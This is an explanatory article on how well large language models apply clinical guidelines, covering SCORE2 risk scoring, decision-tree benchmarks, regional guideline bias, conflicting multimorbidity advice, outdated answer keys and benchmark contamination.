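Applying a guideline takes at least four steps. The model has to find the relevant facts about the patient, compute any score the guideline relies on, pick the branch of the guideline that fits, and state the action. Med Evidence Bench divides similar work into six stages, but most tests mark only the final answer, which doesn't show where a mistake happened. Knowing the step matters because a calculator will fix bad arithmetic but won't help a model that has misread the facts about the patient.

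Tests that separate the steps suggest that models read short vignettes almost perfectly and make most of their mistakes afterward, when they calculate a score or follow a branch of the guideline. With real hospital records, they also make mistakes in the reading step.

### One patient, step by step

SCORE2 is a formula that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death in the next ten years. According to *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention*, it is based on 45 studies of 677,684 people aged 40 to 69 in 13 European countries. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) included it in its 2021 guideline on preventing heart disease.

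A sample vignette in *Benchmarking large language models for cardiovascular risk stratification using clinical vignettes*, the supplement to a Portuguese study, describes a 48-year-old correctional officer who has high blood pressure and doesn't smoke. His clinic blood pressure is 161/102, his total cholesterol is 231 mg/dL and his HDL ("good") cholesterol is 43 mg/dL.

Finding the facts takes care, because the vignette gives both a clinic blood pressure, which SCORE2 uses, and a 24-hour average of 138/86, which it does not. The model must also check for conditions that rule out SCORE2, such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease, because the guideline assigns those patients to a risk category directly. SCORE2 applies to this man, although he is close to the threshold for both conditions. His HbA1c of 6.2% is in the prediabetic range, and his creatinine corresponds to an eGFR of about 62,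 just above the usual cut-off of 60 for kidney disease.

The formula gives each fact a weight and adds up the results, which come to about −0.07 for this patient. It converts that sum into a risk, then adjusts the risk for the country. Portugal counts as moderate-risk:

Risk before adjustment = 1 − 0.9605^exp(−0.07) = 3.7%

Risk after adjustment = 1 − exp(−exp(−0.1565 + 0.8009 × ln(−ln(1 − 0.037)))) = 6.0%

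The branch depends on age. According to *Validation of the European SCORE2 algorithm*, a person under 50 is at high risk from 2.5% and at very high risk from 7.5%. For people aged 50 to 69, the thresholds are 5% and 10%. The officer is 48 and his risk is 6.0%, so he is at high risk. The action is for his doctor to consider treating risk factors such as his LDL cholesterol. If he were at very high risk, the guideline would generally recommend treatment. His blood pressure needs treatment whatever his score.

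Some mistakes would not change the final category. A model that used the 24-hour blood pressure would get 4.4%, which is still high risk for his age. A model that used the correct 6.0% with the thresholds for older patients would also answer "high". Only a model that made both mistakes would put him at low-to-moderate risk.

### Where eleven models lost accuracy

*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 30 such vignettes, each in Portuguese and English. A cardiologist wrote the cases, and three others agreed on the correct facts and risk categories. The prompt did not include the formula, the thresholds or the detailed rules on exceptions, so the models had to supply them from memory.

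The models extracted the standard risk factors almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.97 to 0.99, but did much worse at assigning the final risk category. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.69 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that here penalizes a two-category miss four times as heavily as a one-category miss. Ten of the eleven models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. Results were similar in both languages.

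To find the source of the errors, the team entered the facts each model had extracted into a spreadsheet that applied the SCORE2 formula and thresholds. Kappa rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model. This is strong evidence that the models had read the cases well enough and failed afterward. Since the spreadsheet replaced both the calculation and the thresholds, the improvement doesn't show how much each contributed to the errors.

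The spreadsheet test also covered only the 20 vignettes where SCORE2 applied, so it left out mistakes about when to use the score, and some models made many of them. According to the study's supplement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided that SCORE2 did not apply in 42 of its 60 answers, when the correct number was 20. It gave diabetes as the reason in 16 answers, although only six of the 60 were about patients with diabetes. It may have counted prediabetes, which was in 11 of the 30 vignettes, as diabetes.

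Eight physicians also classified the Portuguese cases. Their pooled kappa was 0.52, lower than GPT-4o's, but with only 30 vignettes the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Individual physicians' kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and their majority vote scored 0.76, higher than any model.

The researchers designed the test to measure what models could do from memory, which no clinic would need. Yet the prompt told the models to use the ESC's online calculator or its printed charts and not to approximate. Few doctors could work out the formula above in their heads either. The results are a good reason to give a model a calculator, but they don't show how well it would do with one.

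### When the facts are harder to find

A calculator helps less when the facts are scattered through hospital documents. Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, had six models compute three heart risk scores from the letters and test reports of 255 patients at a Berlin heart center. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa, to measure how closely the models agreed with cardiologists who had reviewed the same documents.

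Agreement averaged 0.32 for models working alone, about the same as for the scores the treating physicians had recorded (0.31). When software retrieved literature on each item and fixed code did the arithmetic, numerical errors fell sharply but agreement reached only 0.39. It rose to 0.78 when experts also wrote instructions for finding each item, such as inferring diabetes from a recent HbA1c result even if no letter mentioned the diagnosis. The reviewing cardiologists also worked from standardized definitions, which may have favored this version.

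Small reading errors add up in a score with many items. On their own, the models got 91.7% of the items right for CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a seven-item stroke risk score. If errors were independent, they would get all seven right for only about 55% of patients. At the 97.4% accuracy they reached with expert instructions, they would do so for about 83%.

### Following a decision tree

Many guidelines require a series of decisions rather than a formula. *MedGUIDE* tests this with multiple-choice questions whose options are the possible endpoints of one cancer decision tree. Of 25 models released by early 2025, GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 64.4%. When the prompt included the tree, the highest score rose only to 78.3%. Choosing the right tree was easier. A small model trained for the task chose correctly 98% of the time, though these patients already had a cancer diagnosis.

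Some of the remaining errors may come from the questions. The paper prints two samples, and both give away the answer. In one, the team plans to start six cycles of arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy, and the question is what the consolidation therapy should be. The other asks whether to consider whole lung irradiation, and the correct option is to consider it. GPT-4.1 still got the second question wrong until it had the tree.

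*MedGUIDE*'s quality checks were also weak. Six raters, whom the paper calls "medical experts", rated 500 of the 16,000 draft questions, and a model trained on their ratings scored the rest for clinical quality. One rater was a third-year medical student, and the others came from fields such as stem cell biology, genetics and epidemiology. *MedGUIDE* can show that giving a model the decision tree helps, but not how close the model is to a competent oncologist.

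MEGA-CDP, the test in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, scores the model's path as well as its conclusion, because a multiple-choice answer can't show whether the model followed the guideline's decision tree or guessed. GPT-5.2 converted 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into trees and wrote a case for each path. The test set has 7,458 of these cases. The model being tested gets the guideline in its prompt and has to write out each step and then its conclusion.

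To score the path, GPT-5.4 mini rates how well each of the model's steps matches each reference step. The dynamic time warping algorithm then lines up the two sequences to minimize the total mismatch without changing their order. A perfect match scores 0 and a complete mismatch scores 1, and the average is the path cost. Suppose the reference path for the correctional officer is to check for exceptions, compute his risk, and compare it with the threshold. A model that skips the first step but gets the others right scores 1, 0 and 0, so its path cost is 33%.

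In one version of the test, the model sees the whole case at once. In the other, it has to ask for the facts one question at a time, and its questions count as the path. The table shows four of the 16 models tested.

| Model | Path cost, whole case | Correct conclusion, whole case | Path cost, asking questions | Correct conclusion, asking questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 23.7% |
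| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4% | 75.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.2% | 75.8% | 63.7% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 65.1% | 65.3% | 28.7% |

GPT-5.4 followed the reference paths most closely but reached the right conclusion less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3-235B. The 16 models were about 40 points less accurate on average when they had to ask for the facts. Some of that drop may come from the test's dialogue rules, since GPT-5.4 completed only 74.8% of its conversations in the required format.

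A high path cost is harder to interpret than a wrong conclusion. Skipping a check for kidney disease could hurt a patient, but checking for kidney disease before diabetes instead of after it usually would not, and the score penalizes both. The developers had two people judge which of two paths was closer to the reference, and the score agreed with them 90% of the time. This shows that the score measures similarity to the reference path well, but not that a different path is unsafe.

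### Longer reasoning or fixed rules?

If models make mistakes when following a decision tree, a developer could have them reason for longer or not rely on them to follow the tree. MEGA-CDP's results offer little support for longer reasoning. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length before answering reached the right conclusion as often as the standard version (63.0% for both), but its path cost was higher, at 50.2% compared with 34.3%.

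*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, from October 2026, tested both approaches. Its system, MedDEx, divides the work into three parts. A language model reads the case and fills in a value for each condition in the guideline. Ordinary code then follows the tree, so the same facts always lead to the same branch. Finally, the language model writes the answer from the options that remain. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the code, which the researchers checked and froze before the test.

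The researchers compared MedDEx with a single prompt and with several systems that add more reasoning or retrieval. One of these, MedAgents, has several copies of a model play specialists who discuss the case. All the systems had the same guideline information. These are the results with Qwen3-8B, a small model:

| Method | MedGUIDE, correct | MEGA-CDP, agreement with conclusion | MEGA-CDP, similarity of path | Model calls per MEGA-CDP case |
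|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 68.8% | 83.2% | 77.6% | 1.0 |
| MedAgents | 69.4% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 20.5 |
| MedDEx | 69.7% | 96.3% | 80.7% | 2.3 |

On MEGA-CDP, the discussion among specialists used 20 times as many calls as a single prompt and made the answers worse. Fixed rules improved the conclusions by 13 points. The agreement figures allow partial credit, so they aren't comparable with the stricter accuracy figures in the earlier table. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the same cases was only 60.9%.

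The 96.3% also overstates how well fixed rules would work in a hospital. The researchers compiled MedDEx's rules from the trees that come with the benchmark, and GPT-5.2 had used those trees to write the cases and the answer key. If the model extracts the facts correctly, the code will normally reach the expected answer, even if the tree misreads the guideline. A hospital would have to build its own trees and find the mistakes in them.

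On *MedGUIDE*, fixed rules scored less than one point higher than a single prompt. The researchers explain that the rules often left several options open, so the language model had to choose among them.

Another experiment, on lung cancer records from the LungCURE benchmark, kept the patient facts identical and changed only how the system picked one of nine treatment scenarios. The model picked the right scenario 38.3% of the time when given only a list and 59.5% with the guideline's entry rules. Telling it to reason step by step barely changed that figure (58.3%), and adding nine worked examples lowered it to 35.4%. Fixed rules picked the right scenario 79.9% of the time.

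However, reasoning raised the share of answers in the right group of scenarios from 75.2% to 94.2%, the same as for fixed rules. The model could find the right part of the guideline but often missed the exact branch.

Fixed rules fail when their inputs are wrong. In another experiment on the lung cancer records, the rules picked the right scenario 67.0% of the time when they used MedDEx's structured facts and calculated cancer stages. This fell to 24.7% when the same rules used a free-text summary and stages estimated by the model.

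These systems all ran on small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, so the results don't show that the strongest models need fixed rules. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash usually followed a guideline without fixed rules when the text was in its prompt. The case for code is clearest for formulas and numerical thresholds, where the right answer isn't in dispute and a calculator takes almost no work to build. For a long decision tree, a developer also has to consider the work of building it and keeping it up to date.

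### Before the diagnosis is known

Decision-tree tests usually start from a known diagnosis. A doctor often has to start earlier, by listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms (a differential diagnosis). If the right condition is missing from that list, the doctor may never open the right guideline.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case proceeds in stages: possible diagnoses, tests, final diagnosis and treatment. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on listing possible diagnoses, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. Rao and colleagues concluded that models settle on one answer too early and are not ready for unsupervised use with patients.

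The 80% figure depends heavily on the study's marking rule, under which an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a model judges each of eight options correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all eight right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸), a failure rate of 83%. The rule affects final diagnoses much less because a final diagnosis is usually a single item.

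The gap was much smaller on the study's accuracy measure, which gave partial credit. After adjusting for other factors, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on possible diagnoses than on final diagnoses. That is still a substantial weakness, but much less severe than failing four times out of five. We also can't tell from the failure rate whether models settle on one answer too early, because it counts a list that misses one diagnosis out of six the same as a list with only one diagnosis.

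Some of the remaining gap is probably normal, because by the final diagnosis the model has seen the examination and test results, which would make the question easier for a doctor too. The study didn't test doctors, so it can't show whether the early stage is unusually hard for models.

Rao and colleagues also combined the five types of question into one score, called PrIME-LLM. They plotted a model's accuracy on five axes, joined the points, and divided the resulting area by the area for a perfect model. They argue that this score separates models better than plain accuracy does. PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, while accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90. But area grows with the square of the accuracies, so a model with 0.9 on every axis gets 0.81. Much of the extra separation comes from this squaring, and the two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation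 of 0.98.

Models built for reasoning averaged 0.76 on this score, compared with 0.67 for the others. This doesn't contradict the evidence against longer reasoning, because the reasoning group included most of the newest models and the researchers left optional reasoning settings off. With those settings off, the study probably underestimated what some of the models could do.

The tests took place in 2025. Since then, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra have replaced GPT-5, Claude Opus 5.5 has replaced Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and later versions have replaced Gemini 3 Pro. The weakness in listing possible diagnoses appeared in every generation that Rao and colleagues tested, so it may well persist in the new models, but we can't tell from the 2025 failure rates how large it is now.

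## Whose guideline is the right answer?

A model can lose marks for good advice if the answer key follows another country's guideline or an outdated edition. Guidelines also sometimes conflict for the same patient or leave the decision open. A low score may then reflect the choice of answer key as much as the model's ability.

### American advice by default

National guidelines differ partly because health systems weigh cost, speed and radiation differently. For a suspected stroke, US protocols start with a CT scan to rule out bleeding quickly, so that doctors can give clot-dissolving drugs. French protocols favor early MRI, which helps doctors find the cause and predict recovery. Hospitals organize their emergency care around these choices, so advice to use the other scan can disrupt treatment even if both scans are medically sound.

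Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, tested which country's advice models follow. They wrote 30 vignettes about brain and spine imaging in which a US recommendation conflicted with one from France, the UK, Canada or a European society. The main models were OpenAI's o3, the French Mistral Large and the Chinese DeepSeek R1, all from early 2025 or before. When the prompt named no guideline, each model followed the US recommendation in 27 of the 30 cases. When the vignettes were in French, they still did so in 24 to 26.

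The English vignettes didn't specify a country, so the American answer was not wrong. The French results are more worrying, because few doctors who write in French work in the United States. The clearest evidence comes from prompts that named the guideline to use:

| Model | US guideline | Other guideline | Other guideline, with web search | Other guideline, with full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
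| o3 | 76.7% | 36.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.7% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 30.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |

Most of these failures were probably failures of recall, since the full text helped so much. But the team ran the last two tests on the companies' chat websites and the others through their programming interfaces, which may explain some of the gain.

The bias persists in newer models. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of scenarios on points where the US and international editions of BMJ Best Practice differ, and told seven Gemini models which region the patient was in. The models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the US versions. In the international cases, they sometimes used British terms, such as 999 for an ambulance, while applying American thresholds. Web search raised international scores by 4.2 points, and giving the models the correct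 regional edition raised them by 18.9 points, which halved the gap. Giving them the wrong region's edition lowered scores below those they got without help. Neither edition adequately covers poorer countries, where doctors have different tests and drugs available.

A model's country of origin seems to matter less than one might expect. In the imaging study, the French and Chinese models' advice matched American guidelines about as closely as o3's did. Tan and colleagues found one exception. GPT-5 named source guidelines more often than DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen models for most regions, but not for mainland China.

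Language can affect the advice too. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the same description of a patient with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and nausea, 30 times in each of six languages. The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language, but recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic and never in Japanese or Hindi. When the English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, the rate fell to 6.7%.

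Wong concludes that the model guesses the patient's country from the language and applies that country's habits. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rates still ranged from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese when every prompt placed the patient in the United States. The study has no answer key, so it doesn't show which language produced better advice.

### Two diseases, two diets

Guideline panels usually write about one disease at a time, but many patients have several. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* (Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 analysis of a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five common conditions. Following all the relevant guidelines would have put her on 12 medications.

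Their own study tested dietary advice for type 2 diabetes, kidney disease, high blood pressure, obesity, gout and celiac disease. Of its 76 vignettes, 32 combined two conditions that call for conflicting diets, and 12 combined three conditions. Nine models answered every vignette in Turkish and in English, which produced 1,368 responses.

Guidelines often leave such conflicts to the clinician, so the researchers had to write part of the answer key themselves. They wrote 53 rules, and a dietitian approved 49 and corrected the other four. In one vignette, a 46-year-old woman has obesity and kidney disease and weighs 91.5 kg. The study's rule for obesity alone would give her 67 to 100 g of protein a day, to preserve muscle while she loses weight. The kidney guidelines limit her to 37 to 53 g, and the key requires this lower range.

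GPT-6 Luna recommended about 50 g, which was correct. It also recommended about 1,500 calories a day, below the answer key's range of 1,668 to 1,868, and two of the three automated graders flagged this as a safety-critical error. The recommendation would have been correct for obesity alone, for which the study's formula gives roughly 1,310 to 1,560 calories at her actual weight, but it was wrong under the dietitian's rule for her combination of diseases. The researchers acknowledge that other targets could also be correct and that they did not check the rules against patient outcomes.

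The table shows results for seven of the models. The first column gives the weighted share of all checklist items that a model satisfied, and the other columns show how often it fully resolved a conflict as the key required.

| Model | Whole checklist, English | Conflicts resolved, English | Conflicts resolved, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 80% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 89% | 86% |
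| GPT-6 Luna | 87% | 75% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 64% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85% | 64% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 67% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 5% | 0% |

The other two models, both small and adapted for Turkish, resolved no conflicts. The top six scored within ten points of one another on the whole checklist but were spread over 25 points on conflicts in English, so an overall score hides much of the difference that matters for these patients.

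Conflicts look harder in the table than they were, because the last two columns give no credit for partial answers. When partial answers get half credit, the nine models average 0.59 on conflicts and 0.65 on other required advice.

The dietitian also marked 300 checklist items without seeing the graders' verdicts and agreed with them on 90%. But she had approved the rules herself, so the agreement shows only that the graders applied the key as she would have, and another dietitian might have written a different key.

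### The rheumatic fever question

Rheumatic fever is an inflammatory illness that can follow a streptococcal infection and damage the heart. Patients take antibiotics for years to prevent another attack. One question in *AusClinBench*, the Australian test of recall with and without the rule, asks for the minimum duration of this treatment in an Aboriginal teenager who has had one episode and has no heart disease. Epstein's key was ten years or until age 21, based on a 2017 review. The Australian guideline had reduced the ten years to five in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current rule and were marked wrong, while eight gave the 2017 rule and were marked correct.

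Epstein found and corrected the mistake in October 2026. The correction moved each model's score by only 0.7 points, but even that can matter when a test has a pass mark. He had set his at 95% and gave a verdict only when a model's whole margin of error fell on one side of it. The top model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, scored 92.7%, which left the verdict undecided. With the rheumatic fever answer key still wrong, one more wrong key among the answers marked correct would have changed the verdict to a fail, whereas after the correction it would take two.

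The benchmark's automated check for outdated keys missed this one because it only reopened each source and confirmed that the quoted sentence was still there. An old review normally stays online unchanged after a newer document replaces it.

Agreement among models is not a reliable check either. Most models were right about rheumatic fever when the answer key was wrong, but on a billing question eight of nine agreed on an answer that contradicted the official source. Widespread disagreement with a key is still a good reason to recheck the key against its source. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) recommends treating keys as fallible estimates that need continued review. It examines MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical score calculations, and names differences between guideline versions as one source of ambiguity.

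An outdated answer key can also make models look better than they are, because it marks outdated answers as correct. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) used 512 medical questions whose answers had changed as new research appeared, and found that eight models matched the old answers better than the current ones.

### Rules for particular patients

The rheumatic fever question is one of 20 in *AusClinBench* where the answer depends on the patient being Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, or comes from guidance written for these patients. Australia has separate rules for these patients on many vaccines, treatments and subsidies. Models answered 79.5% of the 20 questions correctly from memory, compared with 69.8% of the rest. But most of the 20 are on easier subjects, and there was no clear difference when comparing questions on the same subjects.

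Four of the questions ask about both a non-Indigenous patient and an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander patient. In 112 answers, models got the Indigenous patient's rule wrong 13 times and the other patient's rule wrong six times. In six of the 13, they gave the rule for the general population. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, but the individual errors could be serious. Epstein notes that missing the changed vaccine recommendation, as all 28 models did, would deny a patient a funded vaccine. A test written only for the general population could not detect such errors, and its answer key might count them as correct.

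### Questions without a settled answer

Sometimes a guideline panel decides that the evidence is too weak for a recommendation. *AusClinBench* has five questions about such cases, all on immunization, where the correct response is that the guideline gives no directive. Models gave a directive anyway in 115 of 140 answers (82%).

To detect models that never give a definite answer, Epstein paired each question that has no settled answer with one on the same topic that does. Models got both right in only 23 of 140 pairs. Five questions are too few to rank the models, but the high error rate suggests that models generally tend to give firm advice even when a question has no settled answer.

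Weak recommendations cause a milder form of the same problem. When Wang and Chen tested GPT-4o-mini on American heart guidelines, its errors clustered in weak recommendations and in those based on limited data or expert opinion. Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements, since a weak recommendation leaves room for choice.

In other cases, the choice depends on values rather than evidence. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas in which both options were medically reasonable but favored different values. One is whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will or let them go home. Twenty-five US-based physicians chose an option for every case, and in 24 of the 50 neither option got more than 70% of the votes.

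The 12 models the team tested were much more consistent than the physicians. Each model answered every case ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases. Its answers were no more likely to vary on the cases where the physicians disagreed. This comparison is a little unfair, because each physician answered only once and might have been just as consistent over ten attempts. But it does show that a model's consistency is no evidence that a question has one right answer. A hospital that relies on one model would also apply the same priorities to every patient, whereas patients who see different doctors will encounter different priorities.

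### A tumor board and GPT-5.4

Doctors also depart from guidelines, sometimes deliberately. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with the tumor board at a German university hospital. A tumor board is a meeting where specialists from several fields agree on a cancer patient's treatment. The study covered 30 real patients who had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer and needed a plan for their next steps.

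GPT-5.4 received a written summary of each case and had the guidelines available. It answered three times, and the majority answer counted. A surgical oncologist worked out what the German guideline recommended. The model and the board each matched it fully in 21 of the 30 cases, but not always the same ones:

| | Board followed the guideline | Board departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 followed the guideline | 17 | 4 |
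| GPT-5.4 departed from it | 4 | 5 |

GPT-5.4 alone departed from the guideline in four cases, and it got the main treatment wrong in only one of them. Krollmann and colleagues suggest that both often departed in the same difficult cases, so the model's departures may reflect hard decisions rather than faults in the model. The evidence for this is weak. If their departures had been independent, both would still have followed the guideline in about 15 cases, close to the observed 17.

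GPT-5.4 departed from the guideline on the main treatment in 14 of its 90 separate answers. In six, it recommended further treatment after surgery where the guideline made this optional. It's debatable whether these were errors. The other eight are harder to defend. Four left out further treatment for patients at significant risk, two did not deal properly with cancer in the lining of the abdomen, and two did not fully consider a second cancer.

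Agreement also depended on how much choice the guideline left. It was 80% for pancreatic and stomach cancer, where the choice of treatment after surgery is fairly straightforward, and 50% for bowel cancer, where the decision depends on several test results and the guideline sometimes allows either chemotherapy or observation.

The model and the board received equal scores, but one may still have made better decisions than the other. The board could consider how frail a patient was or whether treatment was practical, while GPT-5.4 had only the written summary, and 21 of the 30 summaries had no information about other illnesses. The study did not establish why the board departed from the guidelines in its nine cases or how the patients did afterward, so some of those departures may have been wise and others mistakes.

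### Guidelines, judgment or outcomes

The main argument for using a guideline as the answer key is that anyone can check it. The document is public and dated, and it usually grades its evidence. *GUIDE* (2026), a proposal for using AI to help write guidelines, adds that the experts on a panel are accountable for the consensus they reach. A key based on a few clinicians' opinions is harder to audit and may change if different clinicians are asked. The physicians in Chandak and colleagues' study agreed only slightly more than by chance (kappa 0.244), although the cases were deliberately divisive.

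The argument for clinicians' judgment is that guidelines describe typical patients. Bergamaschi and colleagues, whose test measures adherence to published recommendations, call adherence an imperfect proxy for quality. They point out that good care often departs from the standard path because of a patient's wishes, other illnesses or what the local hospital can provide. This matters most for older patients with several diseases, for whom following every guideline may be impossible.

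However, a departure from a guideline counts as judgment only if something about the patient explains it. GPT-5.4 often failed this standard, because its recommendations changed between attempts at the same case, where the patient's circumstances were identical. The German team also compared the model's answers with European and US guidelines, and the results were consistent across three attempts in only 68% of the combinations of case and guideline.

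A test should therefore use the current local guideline as its default answer key, accept every option the guideline allows, and have clinicians read the answers that depart from it. They should credit an answer that withholds chemotherapy because the patient is too frail, but not one that simply fails to mention it. In the German study, clinicians would have had to read nine cases.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, reject both standards. They argue that guidelines are coarse and often hide uncertainty and differences between patients, and that a test based on human opinion can't show that a model is better than every expert. They want researchers to train and test models on what happened to real patients after treatment. This would be the best way to find out whether a model's departures from these standards help patients, but it is much harder than marking vignettes, because invented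 patients have no outcomes and researchers can observe only the result of the treatment a real patient received.

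## Do scores survive changes that should not matter?

A model that applies a guideline should give the same advice if someone rewords the case, changes the patient's name or asks again the next day. If its score falls after such a change, the model may have relied on familiar wording or on having seen the question before. But some changes that look harmless alter the clinical question, so a different answer may be right.

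### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train models on text from the web, so test questions posted there can end up in the training data. This is called contamination, and it lets a model score well by remembering answers. The guideline itself can legitimately be in the training data, since a recall question is meant to measure whether the model knows it, but the questions and answer keys should not be. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, notes that testers can sometimes detect contamination afterward but cannot undo it, so its developers keep their questions private.

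One check for contamination is to publish some questions, hold back the rest and compare the scores. *AusClinBench* has 30 public questions and 112 held-out ones. Without the rule in the prompt, its 28 models answered 68.3% of the public questions correctly and 72.0% of the held-out ones, and only seven models did better on the public set. This doesn't rule out contamination, which would raise the public score, because the two sets contain different questions. If the public questions were ten points harder, memorized answers could have added about six points and still left the public score lower. Most of the models had also probably finished training before the benchmark's first release in July 2026, so there may have been little contamination to find yet.

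The held-out questions may not stay unseen either. Epstein sent all 142 questions to three Claude models through a subscription that gave him no control over data collection. He also notes that the benchmark lacks two safeguards. One is a canary string, a unique marker placed in the question files. A later model that can reproduce the marker has probably trained on those files. The other is a published hash, a short fingerprint computed from the held-out questions, which would let outsiders confirm that nobody had changed them.

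Researchers can also look for signs that a model has memorized test questions. For example, they can hide one wrong answer option and ask the model to fill it in, which GPT-4 once did word for word on 57% of questions from a general-knowledge test. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed 12 models only the answer options for 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write each question. According to an automated grader, the two strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time and the weakest 9.3% of the time.

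On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. Without answer options, the figures were 62.9% and 48.4%. Memory could explain these gaps, but so could difficulty, because easy questions are also easier to reconstruct. The reconstructions that the grader accepted contained, on average, only 18.5% of the original's words, so a model may often have inferred the question from distinctive options.

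Even if memorization caused the whole 7.4-point gap, it would add only about two points to the overall score of a model that can reconstruct a quarter of the questions. The true effect could be larger, since a model may have memorized an answer without being able to reconstruct the question.

Testers can avoid old questions by using cases published after a model's training data ends. On *LiveClin* (2026), GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older cases and nearly ten points lower on newer ones. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on newer cases than on the full set, but the largest drop was 3.99%. Both papers attribute the drops to a mixture of contamination and outdated knowledge. These causes are especially hard to separate in a guideline test, because models recall recent recommendations less well anyway.

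### Asking again and rewording

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester first needs to know how much scores vary between identical runs. When Epstein repeated *AusClinBench* with one model, 97.2% of its answers matched across runs. He used temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, so answers from a product with ordinary settings may vary more.

Epstein also tested ten models on reworded versions of 15 questions. Each model gave the same answer on 10 to 14 of them (67% to 93%). He warns that nobody can reproduce this result from the benchmark's own code, because he used separate scripts. The test suggests that rewording a question changes more answers than repeating it does, but it is too small to show how many more, since each changed answer moves a model's figure by almost seven percentage points.

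### When the correct option disappears

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered questions so that remembering the answer would no longer help. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on US licensing exams, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions.

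| Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% | 26.5–36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The table groups three models because the paper's text and its own table disagree about how much each one's score fell. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built for reasoning, fell the least. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the medical problem is the same. They take the drop as a sign of pattern matching.

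The main objection is that the change also makes the question harder, including for people. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. Neither reasoning model's score fell that much, although the students had different questions. Instead of just recognizing the best option, a test taker has to reject every other option, including any that are nearly right. Exam questions often ask for the best next step, and when that option is removed, the second-best step may still be reasonable. The clinician who checked the questions removed 32, but one person may have missed others.

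In Tam and colleagues' own experiment, on general-knowledge questions, 28 models lost 30% to 50% of their accuracy when "none of the above" was correct. They lost very little when the phrase replaced a wrong option, so the phrase itself wasn't the problem. The losses were smallest in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and find that it isn't listed. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) offers an explanation in its title. A model that works this way could fail the altered question even if it had the medical knowledge to answer the original. The drop is therefore better evidence that models are poor at rejecting every option listed than that they had memorized the answers.

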